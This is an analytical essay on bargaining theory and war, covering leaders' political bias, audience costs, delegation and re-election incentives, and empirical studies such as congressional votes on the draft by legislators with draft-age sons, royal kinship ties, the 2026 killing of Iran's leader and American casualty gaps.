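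If only the costs of war are unknown, a peaceful procedure always exists. An arbitrator can propose a split that matches each side's odds of winning, and both leaders will accept it however little they mind war. So the wars in the first example happen because A can gain by gambling, not because no safe deal was available. But an arbitrator who wants to guarantee peace can't give tougher leaders better terms, because then every leader would pretend to be tough. Under any procedure, a leader can expect to gain from being harder to deter only if there is some risk of war. Also under any procedure, a leader with a lower privately known cost is at least as likely to end up at war as one with a higher cost.

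If strength is unknown, there may be no procedure that guarantees peace. In the second example, A expects to win half the time on average, so it needs at least 0.5 − f₁ of the prize. The strongest version of B expects to win 70 per cent of the time, so it needs at least 0.7 − f₂, and every weaker version will claim to be the strongest. The prize can cover both demands only if the felt costs add up to at least 0.2, or half of D. Leaders who feel the full costs just meet this condition, and an arbitrator could keep the peace by giving A 0.4 and B 0.6. If either leader feels only a tenth of their costs, no division of the prize can guarantee peace. A rich outsider could still guarantee it by adding money worth at least 0.09 of the prize if one leader is sheltered, or 0.18 if both are.

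The same method lies behind Liu's condition for guaranteed peace, that the prize must cover what each side would demand at its strongest. A leader's bias toward war raises that sum, but how much depends on the leader's influence at home. In the earlier example, the sum rose from 0.85 to 1.05 when one leader felt none of the cost of war and decided alone. If that leader's citizens also have a say, it is 0.85 plus 0.2 times the leader's share of the influence. Peace is then possible to guarantee as long as that share is no more than three quarters. (This assumes that the leader can receive a political reward at home for accepting a settlement that he would otherwise refuse.)

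Audience costs, the political price that a leader pays at home for backing down, are not part of the sum. If a mediator has ruled out war whatever the leaders say, strong and weak leaders will all say whatever gets them the best terms. They must therefore end up equally well off, after any penalty at home, and at least as well off as the strongest of them would be after a war. Audience costs don't change that minimum because they don't change what a leader expects from war. They affect only how a settlement is shared between the leader and the citizens. Liu does not conclude that audience costs are useless, since they may still discipline leaders when a country is willing to run some risk of war.

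### Settlements that pay the leader and the country in different things

So far both leaders have been bargaining over a single prize. Krainin and Ramsay separate it into public goods, such as security or a settled border, which benefit everyone in a country, and private goods, such as oil income, which go to its elite. Kuwait and the sultanate of Najd, which later became part of Saudi Arabia, agreed in 1922 to share a neutral zone between them. After oil was discovered nearby in 1938, they negotiated a border through the zone and, separately, the rights to explore for oil. The populations gained clearer law and a more secure border, while the elites took most of the oil income.

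In the model, one country makes a single offer to a second country, which may be strong or weak. If a small elite decides for the second country, lowering that elite's share of the costs of war makes the first country more likely to prefer a risky offer to a safe one. If the median voter decides, sheltering the elite makes no difference. This agrees with Kant only for full democracy, and partial reform can make war more likely. When a small elite grows, each member gets a smaller share of any private concession, so the group demands more in total. This continues until the second country's elite is larger than the first's, at which point the first country gives up less by conceding public goods instead.

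The effect of oil or minerals therefore depends on who is bargaining. When one side is a democracy and the other an oligarchy, these private goods can help keep the peace, because the oligarchs can take the oil and leave more of the public goods to the democracy. Between two oligarchies, both elites want the oil, and more of it often makes war more likely. Between two democracies, the amount of oil makes no difference. The model also implies that conflict is least likely when elites are allowed to keep their income from peaceful deals but not the spoils of war.

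Krainin and Ramsay tested some of these predictions on territorial disputes between 1816 and 2001, leaving out the world wars and the Cold War. In their simplest estimate, when a non-democracy claimed territory from another non-democracy, fighting caused deaths in about 0.8 per cent of the years if the territory lacked valuable resources and 2.3 per cent if it had them. When the target was a democracy, the figure was about 0.1 per cent either way. This suggests that resources don't make such mixed pairs less peaceful. Krainin and Ramsay read it as support for the theory, which predicts that resources make these pairs more peaceful. The estimates don't show a clear drop, though a rate so near zero could hardly fall much further.

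A second test compared autocracies run by one person, such as Stalin's Soviet Union, with those run by a party or junta, using data that included the Cold War. In disputes where a party or junta claimed territory from a one-man regime, resources raised the yearly chance of deaths by about 12 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.3 per cent for all pairs of autocracies. The direction of the effect fits the theory, but the estimate rests on only 13 disputes. It falls to about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, after adjusting for military strength and shared borders. Neither test measures how much of war's cost the elites bore.

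## Why a country may want a leader biased toward war

Citizens can benefit from a leader biased toward war, because a rival will pay more for peace with a leader who is eager to fight, and the citizens share in the payment. Jackson and Morelli therefore ask what bias an unbiased citizen would want the leader to have.

If countries cannot pay each other for peace, the citizen wants an unbiased leader, meaning one with a bias of 1. The leader then decides only whether to fight, and an unbiased leader decides as the citizen would. If countries can pay each other and treaties are binding, the leader's bias also affects the size of the payment.

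The idea predates the model. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) describes a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller has no reason to believe him if he says that $16,000 is his limit. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 for paying more, $16,000 becomes his real limit, and the seller must accept it or lose the sale. An agent with different incentives can serve the same purpose. A motorist who threatens to sue after an accident may not follow through, but an insurance company has more reason to, because it has to protect its reputation for future claims. A biased leader is an agent of this kind, and an AI negotiator could be another.

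### What the bias is worth to citizens

Jackson and Morelli illustrate this with the two countries worth 100 from the earlier examples, with even odds, C = 0.1 and G = 0.4. Each country chooses a leader with a bias of either 1 or 3. The table shows each country's expected final wealth, listing the home country first.

| | Rival's leader has a bias of 1 | Rival's leader has a bias of 3 |
|---|---|---|
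| Home leader has a bias of 1 | 100, 100 | 90, 110 |
| Home leader has a bias of 3 | 110, 90 | 90, 90 |

If neither leader is biased, they keep the peace and neither country pays. If only one leader is biased, the other country pays 10. If both are biased, they fight, and each country loses 10 on average.

Citizens who expect the rival to have an unbiased leader therefore gain 10 by choosing a biased one. Their country then gets all of the 20 that peace saves. The rival's citizens get 90, the same as they could expect from fighting.

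Jackson and Morelli compare this to Hawk-Dove, a game in which each player does best to be aggressive against a player who yields and to yield to one who is aggressive. They conclude that, leaving aside random choices, one leader is biased and the other is not in every equilibrium, which the paper defines as an outcome where neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. But citizens who face a leader with a bias of 3 get 90 whether their own leader pays or fights, so they gain nothing by choosing one who pays. Two biased leaders and a war are therefore also an equilibrium under the paper's definition. A slightly smaller bias breaks this tie. With a bias of 2.9, a leader would settle for about 9.7, and the rival's citizens would be slightly better off paying.

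The paper's fifth proposition lets countries choose any bias at all. It assumes that each side has some chance of winning and that a country buying peace pays the least that will work. Some peaceful equilibrium then always exists. In every one of them, neither leader has a bias below 1 and at least one has a bias above it. For the two countries worth 100, the peaceful pairs satisfy

B₁ = 0.5 + 1.5/B₂

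where country 2 has the more biased leader, or the two are equal. The pair 1 and 3 fits, with a payment of 10. So does 1.25 and 2, with a payment of 5, and so does 1.5 and 1.5, with no payment at all. Bias can therefore be defensive: a country whose leader half wants a war is harder to extort. In each of these pairs, the more biased leader demands exactly as much as the other will pay, so any further bias on either side would lead to war.

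War can also be an equilibrium when neither side is indifferent. If both leaders have a bias of 4, each demands 12.5 for peace, and a war costs the citizens of either country only 10 on average. Neither country gains by switching to a milder leader. Such equilibria exist if each country's expected spoils, here 20, exceed what the war would destroy of its own wealth, here 10. (The proposition as stated leaves G out of this condition, but the formulas in its proof require it.)

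Jackson and Morelli find the war equilibria less reasonable than the peaceful ones. A country chooses such an extreme leader only because it expects its rival to do the same. An extreme leader could also benefit a country whose rival had a leader biased against war, but no country has a reason to choose a leader with that bias. If one country chooses first and the other can see its choice, the first picks the highest bias that still avoids war.

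Other work on delegation is less reassuring about what happens when both sides do this. Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, models a negotiation in which each party chooses a representative. One party may gain while the other loses, but often both end up worse off than if they had represented themselves. Jackson and Morelli also cite work by the economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) on competing firms, whose owners can gain by rewarding managers for something other than profit. In Jones's model, the choice of representative doesn't change what happens if the talks fail, whereas choosing a biased leader does, because he decides whether to go to war and his bias affects how much he would mind one.

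### Choosing a leader before the stakes are known

Countries usually choose a leader before they know what crises he will face. Jackson and Morelli add this uncertainty to the example by varying the spoils. The winner takes 40 per cent of the loser's wealth with probability π, as before, and 60 per cent otherwise. Country 1 chooses its leader first, and country 2 responds with a leader whose bias is no more than 1.

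When the spoils are larger, a biased leader demands more. A leader with a bias of 3 now wants 16.7, but his unbiased rival will still pay only 10, so they fight. With a bias of 2, he wants exactly 10 if the spoils are large and 5 if they are small, and the rival pays in both cases. The expected wealth of country 1 is

Bias of 3: 110π + 90(1 − π) = 90 + 20π

Bias of 2: 105π + 110(1 − π) = 110 − 5π

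The more aggressive leader is the better choice if π is above 0.8. At 0.9, for example, he brings his country 108 on average, compared with 105.5 for the safer leader, and he takes it to war one time in ten. The citizens know this when they choose him. They accept some risk of a war that will leave them worse off, because the safer leader would avoid that war but gain less for them the rest of the time.

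Jackson and Morelli conclude that enforceable treaties may indirectly cause wars. When both leaders are unbiased, a treaty always makes peace possible. But it also lets a country profit from threats, which gives its citizens a reason to replace their unbiased leader with a biased one.

The example has a single crisis, while Krainin and Slinkman's version has a long-lived leader. In their version, a country that can select its leader always selects one biased toward war. The outcome then depends on the balance of power. If power is uneven, a country may choose an aggressive leader who eventually takes it to war. They suggest the same could happen in civil wars, where a particularly disadvantaged rebel group might pick an aggressive leader to bargain with the government.

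### Using re-election to set the bias

Citizens may also be able to change a leader's incentives after choosing him. Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, work out how citizens would best reward and punish a leader if they could fix the rule in advance. In the model, the leader privately learns the country's chance of winning a war, then either leaves things as they are or starts a crisis by demanding more. If he starts a crisis, the foreign country either goes to war or makes an offer, and he can accept the offer or fight. He may feel only part of the cost of war, and he values staying in office as much as the whole prize.

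To see how the rule works, suppose the leader's country holds 0.4 of the prize, its chance of winning a war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a war would cost each country 0.1. The leader feels none of that cost. Citizens can see whether he kept the peace, settled a crisis or fought, but they don't know the terms of a settlement.

If the leader keeps his job whatever he does, the probability of war in the model is 60 per cent. Under the best rule, the citizens always keep him if he starts no crisis, 80 per cent of the time if he settles one, and 70 per cent of the time if he fights. He then starts a crisis only if his chance of winning is above 50 per cent. The foreign country offers 0.6, and he rejects this and fights only if his chance of winning is above 70 per cent. The probability of war falls to 30 per cent.

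The 10-point difference between settling and fighting makes up for the cost of war that the leader doesn't feel. The penalty for settling, compared with never starting a crisis, keeps a leader with a weak army from starting one just to get a generous offer. If such leaders did this, the foreign country would stop making generous offers. Ashworth and Ramsay find that the best rule always includes such a penalty, and they note that survey experiments by the political scientist Michael Tomz found voters punishing leaders in this way.

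A 30 per cent chance of war is high, given that the citizens control their leader as well as they can. They would choose the same risk if he felt every cost himself, and would then treat him the same whether he settled or fought. Kant expected citizens to hesitate because they bear the burdens of war, but these citizens accept a substantial risk of war in return for better offers.

When war is more costly, the citizens' best rule for keeping a leader in office can make him more warlike. Suppose war costs each country 0.3 and the leader feels all of his own country's cost. The citizens then do best to give him a 55 per cent chance of staying in office if he settles and a 70 per cent chance if he fights. The higher chance after fighting offsets enough of his reluctance that the foreign country offers 0.85, which he always accepts. If he felt none of the cost, he would already be tough enough,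 and the citizens would lower his chance of staying after a war from 70 per cent to 40. In both cases there is no war, and the citizens have the kind of leader that those in Jackson and Morelli's model would have looked for, one who settles only for a generous offer.

Citizens do better still if they know the terms of the settlement. They can then threaten to remove a leader who accepts less than the most the foreign country would give up to avoid war. The foreign country offers that amount, and again there is no war. The citizens never have to carry out the threat, so a historian who finds no leaders removed over a bad settlement might wrongly conclude that the threat did not exist.

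All of this assumes that voters stick to the rule. In the model, they lose nothing by doing so once the crisis is over. Real voters also have to consider who would replace the leader, and they may not want to dismiss a competent leader for having settled a crisis.

### Would voters choose this way?

Preferring a leader who is keener on war than you are, but not so keen that he will start one, takes some calculation. Hamlin and Jennings, in *Leadership and Conflict*, doubt that voters have much reason to do this calculation. A single vote almost never decides a large election, so a voter can support the candidate he identifies with most strongly, much as he would cheer for a team, without considering how that candidate would bargain.

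In one model, two equally strong groups disagree about a policy, and each elects a leader. The policy can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the typical member of the first group wants 0.25. If the leaders compromise, the policy is the average of their positions. If war would do so much damage that any two leaders would compromise, both groups elect extremists, whose positions offset each other.

But suppose that fighting costs each group 0.4, and the second group's leader wants 1. If an extremist who wants 0 led the first group, the two leaders would fight. The policy would still be 0.5, so the typical member of the first group would lose 0.65, with 0.25 from the policy and 0.4 from the fighting. A leader who wants 0.2 would compromise on 0.6, for a loss of only 0.35. This leader is more moderate than the best choice when compromise is certain. Voters who thought ahead would choose this leader,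 but voters who were cheering might not. Hamlin and Jennings argue that emotional voting can therefore produce more conflict than strategic voting. Their argument is theoretical, but it is a reason not to assume that voters would choose only as much bias as is best for them.

Hawks may also win elections for reasons other than their bargaining value. In *A Model of Conflict and Leadership*, Bandyopadhyay, Chattopadhyay and Oak (2022) study a leader who must decide how much land to concede to insurgents. An able leader can fight at lower cost, so leaders who want to be re-elected concede too little land to look able. Under some conditions, a more hawkish leader is also more likely to be re-elected. The election of hawks is therefore weak evidence that voters chose them for their bargaining value.

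Past bargaining may also affect who wins elections. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) describes how the nuclear agreement with Iran, and the later American withdrawal from it, helped Iranian hardliners win. In its model, a foreign power can usually but not always extract more from a dove than from a hawk, and a hawk is better placed to renegotiate after an election. This supports the claim that hawks get better terms, whether or not voters elect them for that reason.

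### Showing the bias and controlling it

A leader's bias earns a payment only if the rival knows about it. If the rival mistakes a leader with a bias of 3 for an unbiased one, it offers nothing, the leader attacks, and his citizens expect to end up with 90 instead of 100, so they would have done better with an unbiased leader. Schelling similarly argues that any commitment gives up flexibility for nothing unless the other side can see and understand it.

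Every leader would like rivals to think he is hard to satisfy, so his speeches are weak evidence that he is. A leader who really is biased toward war can convince them more easily because the claim is true. Schelling wrote that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it "if his eyes are bloodshot". Visible institutions may be better evidence than a leader's temperament. Ashworth and Ramsay suggest that a volunteer army may insulate a leader from the costs of war more than universal conscription does, and a rival can easily find out which one a country has.

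Control is the harder problem, because a leader whom citizens can easily restrain is not much of a threat. If his fellow citizens could pay him a small sum to stay at peace, a biased leader would be less dangerous but also useless for bargaining, because a rival would expect them to make that payment and would not pay them 10. In the same way, the seller of the house in Schelling's example could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet.

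In Liu's model, a settlement needs the approval of both the leader and the citizens, and if either rejects it there is war. The citizens can therefore block a deal their leader wants but can't force him to accept one, so this check doesn't stop him from choosing war.

Citizens might keep some control without ruining the threat if they can replace the leader only after a delay. Schelling gives the example of a president who negotiates within limits set by law when Congress will not meet again in time to change them. Similarly, if voters cannot remove a leader until the next election, a rival has to deal with him during a crisis, and the voters can replace him afterwards. But the rival may wait for the election, and until then the arrangement does not prevent the leader from starting the war he was supposed only to threaten.

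## Whether politicians with more at stake vote differently on war

These models all assume that the people who decide on war respond to their own share of its costs. This is hard to test because politicians with more at stake usually differ from their colleagues in other ways. A senator who takes money from an arms manufacturer and then votes for war may be doing so because of the money. But the manufacturer may have backed him because he already favoured war, or many of his voters may work in its factories. A fair test needs politicians who differ in how much they would lose from a war but are otherwise as similar as possible.

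*No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) uses the families of members of the US Congress to test whether politicians with more at stake vote differently on war. The United States drafted men, but not women, for both world wars, Korea and Vietnam, and Congress voted repeatedly on the terms of the draft. A legislator with a 20-year-old son had more to lose from these votes than one with a 20-year-old daughter. The sex of a child is close to random, so the comparison resembles a clinical trial, as McGuirk told Tufts Now.

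### Sons, daughters and the draft

The researchers found 248 roll-call votes on conscription from 1917 to 1974. They used newspaper reports from the time to work out which side of each vote favoured the draft, and kept the 140 votes where the answer was clear. A measure's wording could be misleading. Isolationists, for example, supported a First World War amendment that would have let the president conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days, because the original bill imposed conscription without first calling for volunteers. The researchers then traced the legislators' children through census records, obituaries and official biographies. The full sample covers 2,287 legislators, 5,737 children and 26,373 individual votes, 58 per cent of them in favour of conscription.

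McGuirk and colleagues found that legislators with a draft-age son were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription than those with a draft-age daughter. For comparison, belonging to the president's party made a legislator about 11 points more likely to vote for it. The main comparison covered 103 roll calls and 1,427 legislators who had at least one child of draft age. It adjusted for how many children and how many sons each legislator had, so that the result would not simply reflect the effect of raising boys on a politician's views. It left out 37 roll calls on changing the age limits, because such changes could affect a legislator's son in opposite ways. Raising the upper limit from 30 to 35, for example, would keep a 22-year-old eligible for longer but also spread the draft over more men.

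"Draft age" in this comparison includes children up to four years too young to serve, since a boy of 15 might well turn 19 before the war ended. The gap between sons and daughters was 9 to 11 points in this younger group. Among legislators whose children were already within the age limits, it was only 2 to 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. McGuirk and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to sons-in-law, since a woman of 22 may have a husband whom the army could draft, while a girl of 15 probably does not. They had no records of sons-in-law, but the votes of legislators with only daughters fit this explanation. These legislators supported conscription in 61 per cent of votes when a daughter was within the age limits and in 67 per cent otherwise.

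Comparing sons on either side of the upper age limit avoids this problem. A legislator whose only son is 24 has a lot in common with one whose only son is 27, but if the limit is 25, only the first has a son at risk. Support for conscription was 18.8 points higher among legislators whose sons were just above the limit than among those whose sons were just below it. Among legislators with an only daughter, there was no jump at the same age. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 18.8-point difference is wide, roughly 3 to 34 points, so the result does not show that the true effect is larger than in the main comparison.

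The danger to these sons was real but not overwhelming. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that about 1.2 per cent of those who served in the four wars, and about 0.2 per cent of all men who registered for the draft, died in battle. They do not know which of the sons in their data served, and privileged families had ways of avoiding service. According to one source, only 26 sons of legislators served during the Vietnam War. But avoiding the draft also had drawbacks, such as having to join the National Guard or use up political favours.

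### Self-interest or learning

A legislator might oppose the draft to protect his son, or because having a son at risk led him to find out what conscription does to families and persuaded him that it is wrong. In either case he would vote differently from a colleague with a daughter. But if he was persuaded by what he learned, he should go on opposing the draft once his son is too old for it, because other people's sons are still in danger.

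McGuirk and colleagues followed legislators as their youngest child passed the upper age limit for the draft. Before a son reached the limit, his parent's support for conscription hardly changed from year to year. Support was about 12.5 points higher one year after he passed it than one year before (the paper's introduction gives 12.7). This increase is measured relative to legislators whose youngest child was a daughter of the same age. Many legislators seem to have opposed the draft while their own sons could be drafted, then supported it again once their sons were too old.

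The recovery was uneven, however. Compared with the last year in which the son was eligible, support was 2 points higher in the year he passed the limit, 12.5 points higher one year later, 3.5 two years later, and about 12 three years later. The 3.5-point increase is too small to distinguish from zero. It is also possible that legislators were simply reacting to other families' losses, which were more vivid while their own family was in danger, rather than calculating. This distinction may not matter much for the theory of political bias, because either way their concern for the costs faded when they no longer shared them.

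Fixed differences in ideology cannot explain the pattern either. McGuirk and colleagues compared the votes of the same 711 legislators as their children moved into or out of draft age, and having a draft-age son still reduced support by 6 to 11 points.

In Jackson and Morelli's terms, a politician with a draft-age son has more at risk in a war but gets no more of the spoils, so his political bias should be lower. *No Kin In The Game* is the most direct evidence that such a change affects how politicians vote.

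### From the draft to war itself

A legislator who votes against the draft to keep his son at home may still support a war that volunteers will fight. In 1970 the Senate voted on the Hatfield–Goldwater amendment, which would have raised military pay to attract enough volunteers to replace draftees within a year. A senator with a draft-age son could have supported it without wanting the Vietnam War to end any sooner. Giving politicians a personal stake in a war may therefore lead them to shift its risks to other people instead of opposing it.

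McGuirk and colleagues also classified votes by whether a legislator sided with the best-known hawks in Congress against the best-known doves. On measures related to the draft, legislators with draft-age sons were again roughly 7 to 11 points less likely to side with the hawks. On other measures there was no difference, so having a draft-age son probably didn't make legislators more dovish in general. But this is weak evidence about votes on war, because the other measures include about 1,800 roll calls on every subject that came before Congress, and an effect on a few dozen of them could easily be missed in the average.

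The researchers estimate that if every member of Congress had had a draft-age son, 30 of the 88 roll calls that conscription's supporters won would have gone the other way. These include the votes on the Hatfield–Goldwater amendment and on a 1971 Senate proposal to withdraw entirely from Southeast Asia, two years before the Paris peace accords. The estimate assumes that the bills and everyone's expectations would have been the same, which is unlikely in a Congress where every member had a son at risk. The 1971 vote is the closest the study comes to a decision for or against war, and it was about ending a war already under way. So although the study shows that private exposure changes policy, it leaves open whether a lack of exposure starts wars.

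The study also doesn't show which legislators weighed the costs correctly. A son at risk raises a politician's cost weight, as defined earlier, but the study doesn't show whether this brings the weight closer to 1 or pushes it above 1. During the First World War, when conscription was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. By the Cold War, conscription had become unpopular and the disadvantage had disappeared. If the country did need a draft in 1917, the legislators with draft-age sons may have been the ones who misjudged it, by giving their own families' losses too much weight.

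In 1917 Hubert Stephens of Mississippi proposed an amendment to make members of Congress subject to the draft. Frank Clark of Florida complained that members would otherwise send young boys to fight "while our precious hides are exempt". The House rejected the amendment by 130 votes to 86.

### What defeat costs a leader

Heads of government usually have more influence over whether a country fights than a legislator, who is one voter among hundreds, and some of them stand to lose more than an election. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) collected data on how leaders lost office and what happened to them next. About 8 per cent of those who left by regular means, such as an election or a term limit, suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 per cent of those who lost power irregularly, typically in a coup.

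International conflict had little effect on a leader's risk of losing office by regular means, but a significant effect on the risk of irregular removal. The University of Rochester's *Leaders and Conflict*, which summarises Goemans's wider research, adds that leaders are significantly more likely to face exile, jail or death after losing a war than if they had fought none. A ruler like Kant's may therefore have more to fear from war than he appears to. But exile is not always a severe punishment. Idi Amin of Uganda lost a war with Tanzania in 1979 and later lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until his death.

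A heavy personal penalty makes a leader careful only if it depends on how badly the country does. Goemans argues that German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing because of what they expected to happen to them afterwards. Suppose a leader thinks his rivals will jail him whether he accepts a mildly unfavourable peace or fights on until the army collapses. If he fights on, he has perhaps one chance in ten of winning and staying free. He has a great deal at stake in the war as a whole, but another year of fighting won't add to his punishment, however many soldiers it kills, so those deaths give him no personal reason to stop.

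A leader in danger at home can also benefit personally from war. In 1978 Amin purged his inner circle, and soldiers loyal to his ousted deputy revolted. When the survivors fled into Tanzania, he sent troops after them, which began the war. Goemans reports that contemporaries agreed Amin's main purpose was to deal with the threat from his own army. War lets a leader send possible plotters to the front. Goemans also counts the Falklands War and Napoleon's invasion of Egypt among the conflicts that leaders began to forestall a coup. A leader who fears a coup may be safer at war than at peace, and a neighbour can't easily offer him the same protection in a treaty.

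It is less clear how often this happens. Goemans's 2008 paper concludes that leaders have this motive only if they fear irregular removal. The Rochester summary finds that leaders in general start conflicts when they are secure in office, and that the risk of conflict makes them less secure. Goemans also cites his earlier work with the political scientist Giacomo Chiozza, in which victory did not significantly lengthen a leader's time in office. Winston Churchill, Bülent Ecevit of Turkey and George H. W. Bush all lost elections after winning wars. If voters often fail to reward victory, an elected leader's share of the gains may be smaller than he hopes, and realising this should reduce his political bias.

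### Combat experience and family ties

Leaders may also judge the costs of a war by what they have seen of earlier ones. Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, examined the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004. The leaders most likely to start wars and lesser military disputes were former rebels and those who had served in the military without seeing combat. Horowitz gives Kaiser Wilhelm II and Saddam Hussein as examples of the second group (*Political Science Prof at Penn Explores 'Why Leaders Fight'*, University of Pennsylvania). In his view, these leaders came to favour force through military life "but without facing the risk of death".

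A president who was once an infantry officer is no more likely to die in the next war than one who was a lawyer. His experience therefore does not change his own share of the costs, though it may change how much of the soldiers' share he feels. McGuirk and colleagues did not find this kind of learning in Congress. The two results are compatible, because having a son of draft age teaches much less about war than being shot at. But nobody assigned these leaders to combat at random, and people who seek out or avoid danger in their youth may differ in other lasting ways.

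Danger does not always make people cautious, as the former rebels illustrate. Most of them had risked their lives. In a post on the Cambridge Blog, Horowitz and his co-authors point out that rebellion usually fails, so those who join one tend to be risk-takers, and those who reach power that way have seen their risk-taking succeed.

Family ties can give a ruler a stake in the other side's losses. In the earlier example, two countries divide a prize worth 1, and a war would give them even odds and cost each 0.1. If A's king feels the full cost of war to his own country, he will accept any share above 0.4. If B's king is his cousin, and A's king counts a fifth of his cousin's gains and losses as his own, he will accept any share above 0.35. He accepts less partly because he minds what the war would cost B, and partly because his cousin gains any territory he gives up. If his cousin feels the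 same way, the bargaining range grows from 0.2 to 0.3.

Benzell and Cooke (2021), in *A Network of Thrones*, tested whether kinship ties between rulers prevented wars in Europe between 1495 and 1918. Kings arranged marriages partly for political reasons, so fewer wars between related kings would not prove that kinship kept the peace. Benzell and Cooke therefore looked at what happened after a relative shared by two rulers died of causes unrelated to politics, which weakened the tie between their courts without changing their disputes. Wars became substantially more frequent and longer after these deaths. The share of European monarchs with kinship ties also tripled over the period, which Benzell and Cooke think helps to explain why wars became less common.

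The family ties may have worked in ways that had little to do with how much rulers stood to lose from war. The American Economic Association's summary of the research notes that royal families were also channels for diplomacy and trade, and that a princess at a foreign court could act as a representative, a spy or a hostage. In the bargaining model, a reliable channel between courts would reduce private information, and a hostage would make a promise easier to believe. Only the hostage clearly gives the ruler more to lose from war, much as a draft-age son does. The ties also did not always prevent war, since the British king and the German emperor who went to war in 1914 were first cousins.

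### Leaders as targets

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel opened a war against Iran with a strike that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several members of his family. Duroy and Trenta (2026) write in Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* that neither country had directly killed a sitting head of state before. During the Cold War, governments that plotted against foreign leaders did so covertly. When the United States later targeted Muammar Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein, it took care to say their deaths would have been incidental, whereas in 2026 the United States and Israel openly took credit for killing Khamenei.

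Lawyers disagree about whether international law ever prohibited killing state leaders. Verfassungsblog's *Does International Law Prohibit the Assassination of State Leaders?* (2026) argues that no general norm forbids it. Leaders may have held back in the past more from self-interest than from legal obligation. The Washington Monthly (2026) writes that a leader who treats killing other leaders as legitimate makes it "open season" on himself. If so, leaders on opposing sides had been protecting one another from a danger of war that their soldiers could not escape.

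Ending that protection seems like a way to make leaders count the costs of war, though so far the danger has fallen mainly on the leaders of weaker countries. Suppose both leaders in the bargaining model are sheltered and feel costs of only 0.01 each, so that the range of peaceful deals runs from 0.49 to 0.51. If war now also puts B's leader in personal danger, and he minds this as much as losing a tenth of the prize, he will concede up to 0.61. This adds more peaceful deals, but all of them favour A. A's leader is as willing to fight as before, and he now has a reason to demand more.

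The threat also loses its force if a leader cannot make himself safe by giving in. The strike on Khamenei came while Iran and the United States were negotiating. *Trump Officials Discuss Killing More Iranian Leaders* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in November 2026 American officials were debating whether to kill more Iranian leaders to remove hardliners, and that some of them warned this would undermine future talks. A leader who expects the other side to try to kill him even if he signs is in the same position as one who expects jail after any peace.

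Leaders who can be killed in a surprise attack also give the enemy a reason to strike first. According to an analysis in Just Security, the attackers timed the February strike to catch Iran's leaders gathered in one place. In the earlier example, no peaceful split would hold if attacking first raised a side's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. The chance to remove an entire government in one morning might be worth that much, at least to a country that expects the enemy to collapse without its leaders.

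Iran did not collapse. It rapidly replaced its dead leaders and kept fighting until the two sides agreed in June to halt the conflict, according to Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who succeeded him, was reportedly badly injured in the same strike and had still not appeared in public by mid-July, according to The New York Sun's *‘Hit Them Very Hard,’ Trump Says*. Few modern heads of state can have had so much personal experience of what war costs, yet his country fought on for more than three months. A single case cannot rule out that it would have fought even longer under a leader who felt safe. But killing leaders also changes who replaces them, and DePetris (2026) warns in his title that *Targeting Iran’s leaders will create a more dangerous regime*. If the only people willing to take the job care little about the danger, the next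 threat will have less effect on them.

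## Unequal casualties and public support for war

Members of Congress answer to voters, and voters also differ in how much they stand to lose from a war, so a democracy can be biased toward war even without a biased leader. Suppose a country has three districts of equal size and goes to war if at least two vote for it. War would bring gains worth 15, shared equally, and deaths counted as a loss of 18. If the deaths fall equally, each district gains 5 and loses 6, and all three vote against war. But if one district bears 14 of the loss and the others bear 2 each, those two each have a net gain of 3 and outvote the third. The pivotal voter's district then receives a third of the gains and bears a ninth of the losses, which is a political bias of 3 in Jackson and Morelli's terms.

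By September 2008, more than five years into the Iraq war, Boston had lost three soldiers there, according to Boston University. Neighbouring Cambridge, with just over 100,000 people, had lost none. People in the two cities were much like the public Adam Smith described, which followed its country's wars in the newspapers.

### How unequal American war deaths have been

The political scientist Douglas Kriner and the law professor Francis Shen have done the most extensive work on the casualty gap, the difference in war deaths between richer and poorer communities. The US Department of Defense does not publish the family incomes of dead soldiers, so Kriner and Shen (2016), in *Invisible Inequality*, matched more than 500,000 American casualties to census data on their home communities. They used counties for the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, and smaller census places for Iraq and Afghanistan.

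Kriner and Shen found no income gap between communities with high death rates and other communities in the Second World War. In later wars, the communities with high death rates were poorer. The table uses figures from their book *America's Casualty Gap* to give the difference in median family income, in 2000 dollars, and the share of deaths from communities at different income levels.

| War | Income gap | Deaths from the poorest three tenths | Deaths from the middle four tenths | Deaths from the richest three tenths |
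|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | $5,500 | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Vietnam | $8,200 | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| Iraq | Over $11,000 (with Afghanistan) | 38% | 39% | 23% |

A change in method probably explains some of the apparent doubling of the income gap between Korea and Iraq. For the earlier wars, Kriner and Shen compared the quarter of counties with the highest death rates with all other counties. For Iraq and Afghanistan, they took the places that had lost anyone and compared the quarter with the highest death rates with places that had lost no one, which tends to give a larger gap. The cut-off for this top group was 9.31 deaths per 10,000 men, so a single death was enough to include any town with fewer than about 1,070 men. The shares of deaths avoid these problems and show a smaller increase.

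The relationship between income and death rates remained after Kriner and Shen adjusted for unemployment, race, age, region and other differences among 19,413 places. But their model explained only about a tenth of 1 per cent of the variation in death rates, so a town's income predicts very little about whether it lost someone. They found no racial casualty gap, and in the Iraq war, places with a larger Black population had lower death rates than otherwise similar places.

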